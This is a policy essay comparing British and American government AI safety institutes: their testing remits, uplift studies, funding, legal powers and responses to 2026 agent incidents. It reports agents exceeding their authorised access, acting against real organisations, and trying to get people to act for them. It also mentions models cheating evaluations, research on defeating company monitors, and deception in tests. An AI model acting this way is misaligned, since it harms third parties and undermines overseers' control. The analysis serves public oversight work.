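The taskforce covers nuclear security, but the US institute's examples of demonstrable risks do not include it. NIST introduces those examples with "such as", so the institute may still work on nuclear risks.

The omission probably has a legal explanation. Lutnick told the institute to lead unclassified evaluations, but a serious set of test questions about nuclear weapon design would be classified. American law treats information about such design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone outside government.

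The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, is the natural body to test AI models for nuclear risks. In his 2023 executive order, Biden directed the department to build tools for such tests. In his national security memorandum of October 2024, he assigned the testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after the weapons. That agency has also worked with Anthropic on a filter that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear technology. No recent public document confirms who runs the tests now, but no other agency is an obvious candidate.

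British officials have said even less. They mention chemical and biological risks in their research agenda, but not nuclear ones. They also withhold the details of their work on dual-use science, which could include testing AI models for nuclear risks. If it does, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, would be an obvious partner.

A gap in testing AI models for nuclear risks would do less damage than one in biology. Building a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely and a chatbot cannot supply. Biological materials are easier to get, so a lack of expertise is a larger part of what stops people.

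| Risk | Who tests in Britain | Who tests in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The UK institute, with the National Cyber Security Centre | The US institute; the NSA for the classified benchmark |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The UK institute, with defence and security partners | The US institute, with other members of TRAINS |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not public | Probably the Department of Energy |
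| Loss of control | The UK institute | No body named in the US institute's tasks |

### What an uplift study measures

A model that answers every question about a laboratory method correctly may still be little help to a beginner who spills the sample. Researchers run uplift studies to measure how much a model helps people complete a task. They give volunteers the same task and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. Graders then count the successes, ideally without knowing which group each volunteer was in.

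The UK institute planned studies of this kind in 2025 to test whether AI lets unskilled people carry out cyber tasks they could not otherwise do. The US institute's guidance on such studies is still a draft, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

In a harmless hypothetical example, 100 people with no laboratory training have one afternoon to measure the acid in a bottle of vinegar to within 2%. Ten of the 50 with only the internet succeed, compared with 15 of the 50 who also have a chatbot. The success rates are 20% and 30%, so the measured uplift is 10 percentage points.

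Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if we repeated the study with new volunteers, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so it runs from about minus 7 points to plus 27. The data are compatible with a chatbot that slightly lowers the success rate and with one that more than doubles it. A campaigner could still truthfully report that the chatbot raised the success rate by half, and the developer that the study found no statistically significant effect.

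A bigger study would help. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is feasible in a study of vinegar, but much harder when every volunteer needs several weeks at a supervised laboratory bench. A new model may also come out before the last volunteer finishes.

Other problems remain even with enough volunteers. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so the group with "only the internet" gets some AI help too, and the study will understate what AI adds. Volunteers who are good at questioning a chatbot will gain more from it. Researchers also have to substitute a safe task for the dangerous one, and a poor choice could skew the result in either direction.

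Given these limits, it is unwise to insist that a risk be demonstrable, in the sense of statistically significant, before a public body works on it. Suppose the task had been a safe substitute for a difficult step in growing a pathogen, and the result had been the same. The study would not have ruled out an uplift of 27 points, which would be alarming. A sensible official would ask for a larger study and perhaps for stronger safeguards in the meantime, but could ignore the same result for vinegar.

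### The case for and against studying loss of control

The risk of loss of control is even harder to demonstrate, because it depends partly on what a system would do when nobody is watching. The UK institute names alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Alignment means making a system's goals match what people intend. Control means restrictions and supervision that would prevent serious harm even if alignment failed. Autonomy is how much a system can do without human help.

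The institute's researchers borrow methods from nuclear and aviation engineering, such as fault trees, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the failures that could have caused it. They then split a dangerous ability into smaller ones and test each in a mock environment. By May 2025 they had 50 tasks for testing a system's ability to copy itself across the internet. They also study propensity, which is how likely a model is to take a harmful action it is capable of. In July 2026 the institute described its attempts to find weaknesses in the systems AI companies use to monitor their models.

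The best argument for this work is that it takes years and may be needed suddenly. If governments waited until there was a system that people could not correct, they would have no tested methods ready and might not get a second chance. Risks could also become harder to demonstrate over time, since a model that is good at deception may behave well whenever its situation looks like a test.

The American choice was easier to defend in June 2025 than it is now. Much of the evidence then came from staged experiments, which show that a model can misbehave but not how often it will in ordinary work. A small body had plenty of more concrete subjects to study. Developers also have a commercial reason to solve the problem themselves, because customers don't want to buy an agent that ignores instructions.

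That last argument holds for a fault that annoys the customer, but it is weaker when an agent damages somebody else's computers or when a developer is rushing to release a model before its competitors do.

The Congressional Research Service describes a broader American shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from outside attack. Protecting an AI agent from attackers doesn't help when the agent itself causes the problem.

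### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all reported cases in which agents did things their operators did not intend. According to Narayan's statement to Parliament, operators had typically given an agent a task and left it alone for hours or days. Agents reached real computer systems they were not supposed to enter. In one case, hundreds of them coordinated over several days in ways nobody had planned, and in others, agents tried to get real people to act for them.

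The most awkward case happened during the UK institute's own safety testing. In its cyber tests, OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It concluded that the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents can now do harm without anyone deliberately misusing them.

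Narayan also gave reasons for calm. Every incident happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some agents had been told they were in a simulation and continued to treat the real internet as part of it. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

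On this account, the incidents were more like industrial accidents than a rebellion. But staff at leading AI companies and the British government's testing body had failed to apply those practices, so we can hardly expect an ordinary business to do better. The affected organisations had also met their countries' cybersecurity standards.

The incidents demonstrated part of loss of control, because the agents plainly acted against their operators' intentions. As far as anyone has reported, though, the operators could stop them once they noticed. An agent that people cannot stop remains a prediction, although it is now fewer steps away from what has already happened.

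British ministers responded by treating loss of control as a security problem alongside weapons. They committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other to give the government a way to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

### Has American work widened in practice?

American officials were already working on such incidents before the summer. On 14 May 2026, in response to Trump's AI Action Plan, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants. They discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). But the report came from NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme, so it does not show that the institute had taken on a new subject.

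Better evidence came on 16 October, when the institute, the NSA and CISA published guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from limiting what an agent can reach to notifying the government after an incident. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), it was the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where developers test AI.

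The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. An action that an attacker tricks the agent into taking counts as instructed, so the definition excludes the attacks covered by the institute's earlier hijacking tests. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking to include unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical machinery.

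They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from near-misses, which are much more common than crashes. AI developers could also learn from near-misses if they reported them, but the American practices are voluntary. The agencies have left severity scores for future work.

The US institute has therefore widened its work to include loss of control, at least in its advice to developers. Its published testing has changed less. Like the UK institute, it has studied models that cheat in evaluations, but mainly because cheating makes test scores misleading. It may also be testing American models for actions they weren't instructed to take and giving the results to developers in confidence.

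Lutnick's second task would allow such tests, because an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers without being told to is now a demonstrable risk to national security.

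## Whether a narrow body needs legal powers, money and independence

Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. If British testers found that a new model gave serious help with growing a pathogen, they could warn the developer and tell ministers. If the developer thought its safeguards were good enough, ministers would have to rely on persuasion, because Britain has no legislation on the safety of frontier AI.

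Defenders of this arrangement argue that a small body with few subjects gets to know them well, and that companies will show it things they would hide from an enforcer. Both arguments have some merit, but building expertise also costs money, and the companies' cooperation depends partly on the American government.

### What each institute can spend

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

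The US institute had about $15 million for the financial year that ended in September 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Congress provided up to $10 million of this, and the rest came from a government loan spread over two years. At $1.33 to the pound, the British institute had nearly six times as much.

The last public figure for the US institute's staff was about 30, in January 2025. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at roughly $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the institute bought nothing else.

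IFP also worked out what the institute would need to do everything that Howard Lutnick and Trump's AI Action Plan have asked of it. The answer was $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version:

| Work | Yearly cost if fully funded | What the $26 million version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Hire some, but run no joint projects with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
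| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Basic evaluations and baseline standards |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | Core tests of new American and foreign models |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | A small standards team and occasional meetings |
| Leadership, support staff, computing, contracts and overheads | About $32 million | A smaller version of the same |

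The full estimate is close to the British institute's actual budget, partly because IFP used British staffing levels as a benchmark, so the match doesn't independently confirm either figure. The estimate may also be too low, because IFP assumes that a finished set of tests can run for many years before it needs major changes, and cyber tests have been going out of date much faster.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its institute the same share of the government budget as Britain does, which looks exaggerated. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending about $7 trillion, which gives a figure nearer $350 million. The American institute is still very cheap by either measure.

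Trump's budget request for the year that began in October 2026 included $27 million for the institute, just above IFP's minimum. Of this, $16 million was for expansion, including faster tests of frontier systems and more work on Chinese models. Officials wrote the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

A narrow list of harms does not by itself ensure that a body studies them in depth. The US institute has a shorter list than the UK institute, but it also has to track Chinese competition, promote the use of AI and argue against foreign regulation, with about a sixth of the funding.

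The British institute may soon have more money. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The office did not say how much of this would go to the institute.

### How far goodwill goes

A narrow remit probably does make cooperation easier. Companies have good reasons to cooperate with a security tester, which charges nothing and finds flaws that criminals might otherwise find first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. A company would gain less from a test for bias, since a rejected job applicant's lawyer might later ask for the results.

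But relying on developers' goodwill has reportedly failed before. According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Commons science committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that the institute could not get some models before release, although developers had agreed at Sunak's summit in November 2023 to provide them.

A more serious interruption came in September 2026. The White House asked leading developers to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute got its access back after 17 days. It was vulnerable, even with an unchanged remit and no new powers, because most of the companies it tests are American and have to keep on good terms with Washington.

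American agencies aren't guaranteed access either. According to IFP, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA still could not use Mythos weeks after its release.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Had such a law been in force in September, an American company caught between the two governments might have delayed its British launch, which would have hurt British customers more than the company. The law would have more force over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It would also let companies tell the White House that testing was a legal duty rather than a favour.

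### The committee's ten gaps

Parliament's fullest response to these problems is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. Liam Byrne, a former Labour minister, chairs the committee, whose members are backbench MPs from Britain's three largest parties. They praised the institute's "invaluable work" but found that it cannot count on companies' goodwill to see new models before release or to learn about incidents. Nor does goodwill ensure that a company will act if the institute disagrees with it about safety.

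On 13 October the committee took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and asked how they work with the institute, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

It identified ten gaps in the British framework. Most of them concern what the state can make a developer do, and only the first is mainly about which harms matter:

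| Gap | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Scope |
| 2. No statutory power to get access to models | Powers |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Powers |
| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models | Powers, and scope, since the harm may come before release |
| 5. No evidence of safety before release | Powers |
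| 6. No mandatory reporting of incidents | Powers |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Powers |
| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Powers |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Rights of people who suffer harm |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Rights of employees |

Adding bias or privacy to the institute's research agenda would not close any of the seven gaps in its powers. The power to stop a release could help a woman rejected by a biased hiring program only if Parliament also made discrimination a ground for using it.

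The first gap affects several of the others. An official with the power to halt a release needs a rule for when to use it. Uplift studies can inform that rule, but experiments cannot determine how much extra risk a country should tolerate. The committee concluded that the government must make such decisions, since it answers to Parliament. Peter Kyle gave a similar reason for removing bias from the institute's remit in 2025, but by the committee's reasoning, the acceptable level of risk from weapons is just as political.

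The committee wants more than new powers over frontier developers. It thinks five approaches may be necessary together:

- specific laws and rules for known risks;
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- making it a crime to misuse models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

Digital rights and a general duty to prevent harm could cover many of the everyday problems that the institute leaves out. The committee asked the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together. It also wants ministers to protect and strengthen the institute's voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talented staff, so it evidently thinks goodwill will still be needed alongside legislation. In its summary, the committee does not assign the new powers to the institute or any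 other body.

### Research body or regulator

Ministers who wanted to close these gaps could leave the institute as a research body, turn it into a regulator, or set up a regulator beside it.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, prefers a research body. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the UK's AI safety institute independent and keeping it technical. If ministers begin with a narrow bill on AI safety, the think tank wants it to build up regulators' abilities and improve the science of testing, and wants ministers to present it as only a first step. The case for doing the science first is that a law fixes whatever it requires. If Parliament had written the tests of early 2024 into a statute, developers might still be passing them today with models that behave quite differently when they run unsupervised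 for days.

Under this option, however, the institute could still find a dangerous flaw and fail to persuade anyone to act on it.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules for the most powerful systems, would make the institute the regulator. The best reason to do so is that few experts can judge a frontier model, many of them can earn more at an AI company, and a second public body would compete for the same candidates. A single organisation could also issue an order within days of testing a model. A separate regulator might spend weeks repeating the work, long enough for a company to release the model.

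But an institute that issued orders would have to defend them in court. Its researchers would spend time on witness statements, and its lawyers might not let it publish uncertain results that a company could use against it. It would also be judging whether its own tests were good enough, and the Federation of American Scientists makes the same objection to the NSA's role in America. And if ministers kept the present remit, the new regulator would not cover discrimination.

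A separate regulator could cover much more. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), treats equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy as key risks, and considers how hard it can be for people to identify what caused a breach of their rights. The institute could stay small and run tests when the regulator asked for them, much as police forces asked the National Physical Laboratory to test facial recognition.

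The government's reply of 20 November emphasised the existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That answer is reasonable for hiring or lending but weak for frontier models, because no existing regulator has the job of deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a way for the institute to gain influence without new powers over developers. It could help set requirements for private firms that test AI, and Britain's national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them. Government departments and operators of power stations or hospitals could then require the AI they buy to be tested by a certified firm. The institute would depend less on early access to models, though it would need a wider mandate. The scheme would only influence companies that want those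 customers, so it would not affect a developer that simply puts its model's weights on the internet.

On balance, a separate regulator looks best for Britain if Parliament will fund one, because the institute could keep its narrow remit without leaving problems outside it to voluntary action. If the new regulator would be unable to hire staff, it would be better to give the institute a few powers instead.

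### Would powers cost the companies' trust?

Ministers could grant some powers without others. A right to examine a model is a much smaller threat to a company than a right to fine it or block its product.

In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can require evidence, but its purpose is to prevent future accidents, and it does not apportion blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, makes and enforces safety rules. Pilots and airlines therefore have reason to be frank with the investigators, even though the investigators have legal powers.

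Giving an AI tester legal powers could make developers less frank with it. At present, a developer's engineer can tell the institute about an odd result that nobody yet understands. If the institute could fine the developer, the company's lawyers would want to read the message first. The loss of frankness would be hard to measure, because nobody outside the company would know which messages engineers had stopped sending.

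One recent case in Brussels tests the claim. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, yet Anthropic and OpenAI gave it documents about their agents' break-ins before it sent any formal request. The office's power to fine them did not stop the companies from cooperating, though they did not volunteer everything it wanted. This is only one episode, and the companies knew that the office could demand the documents anyway. It is also weak evidence about whether they would let a regulator's staff work as closely with their engineers as the British institute's staff do.

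Voluntary access also has limits. Byrne complained to the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published work. A company may have sound reasons for redacting evidence, such as keeping its methods from competitors. But if it decides both what evaluators see and what they publish, the public has to take much on trust.

The American House bill would limit how regulators use what companies share, and Britain could adopt a weaker version. Routine test results would stay confidential, but the institute would have to tell a regulator about a serious and immediate danger. Companies would know in advance what they risked by being candid.

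### Independence from ministers, companies and Washington

Kyle dropped bias from the British institute's work simply by announcing the change, and Lutnick rewrote the American institute's tasks without a vote in Congress. A body set up by law would be harder to redirect, which is the main attraction of the Tony Blair Institute's proposal. Such a body might also find it easier to report that a government department was using a dangerous system.

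Independence from ministers also means less access to them, though. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Few independent agencies have a senior official with that kind of access.

The institute presumably now answers to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, though this is still unclear. Its interim director in June was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By the end of November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

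Independence from companies depends partly on funding. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which businesses and charities could pay for some of NIST's projects, including the institute's partnerships and fellowships. Congress would still fund the core work, but an institute that tests a company's models should be wary of taking that company's money, even indirectly. IFP's other suggestion avoids this problem because the money would come from NIST's own $1.1 billion laboratories account, about 70% of which NIST can spend flexibly.

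People also move between government and AI companies. In the House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA is separate from the institute, but both deal with the same few companies and recruit from the same small group of experts.

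### The letter of 29 November and the government's reply

The institute has no power to compel ministers either, but it can get their attention. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though they were highly uncertain how far it would go.

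They wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham had the institute publish the letter and read from it to senior MPs the next day. He said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would rest on four principles:

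- people can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Byrne told him that these principles echoed his committee's report. They overlap with the gaps on control, verification and incident reporting, but they don't cover compensation or whistleblowers, and as principles they aren't binding.

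The episode gives some support to the case for a research body, since Burnham was quoting the institute's warning to MPs a day after its directors sent it. But he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had heard similar worries from the companies. The episode also shows the limit of that kind of influence, because the directors' warning that safety techniques might fail led only to a request for the institute to draft standards and an offer of its help to companies that want it.

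Burnham indicated that international principles should come before an AI bill and gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter. Meanwhile, ministers are relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under cybersecurity rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham accepted that this bill does not fully deal with AI.

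The government had been moving slowly towards intervention. In April Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that most AI should be regulated where people use it and that the institute's role was to build evidence, according to parliamentary records republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September, after the summer's incidents, Narayan (2026) was telling Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how strict the rules should be and which risks they should address.

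There is a fair case for putting international agreement first, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a British law would miss much of what they do, and companies find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the support of both countries. Trump's science adviser has argued against international structures that might constrain innovation, and Britain will not chair a G20 leaders' meeting until November 2027. Burnham himself acknowledged that safeguards may have to start before then.

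Britain could close some of the ten gaps without waiting for the G20. Parliament could require developers that sell models in Britain to let the institute examine those models and to report serious incidents. It could also protect employees in London who report safety concerns. It is harder for one country to stop the development of a dangerous model. If Britain alone ordered a developer to stop, the developer could continue the work in California or Hangzhou.
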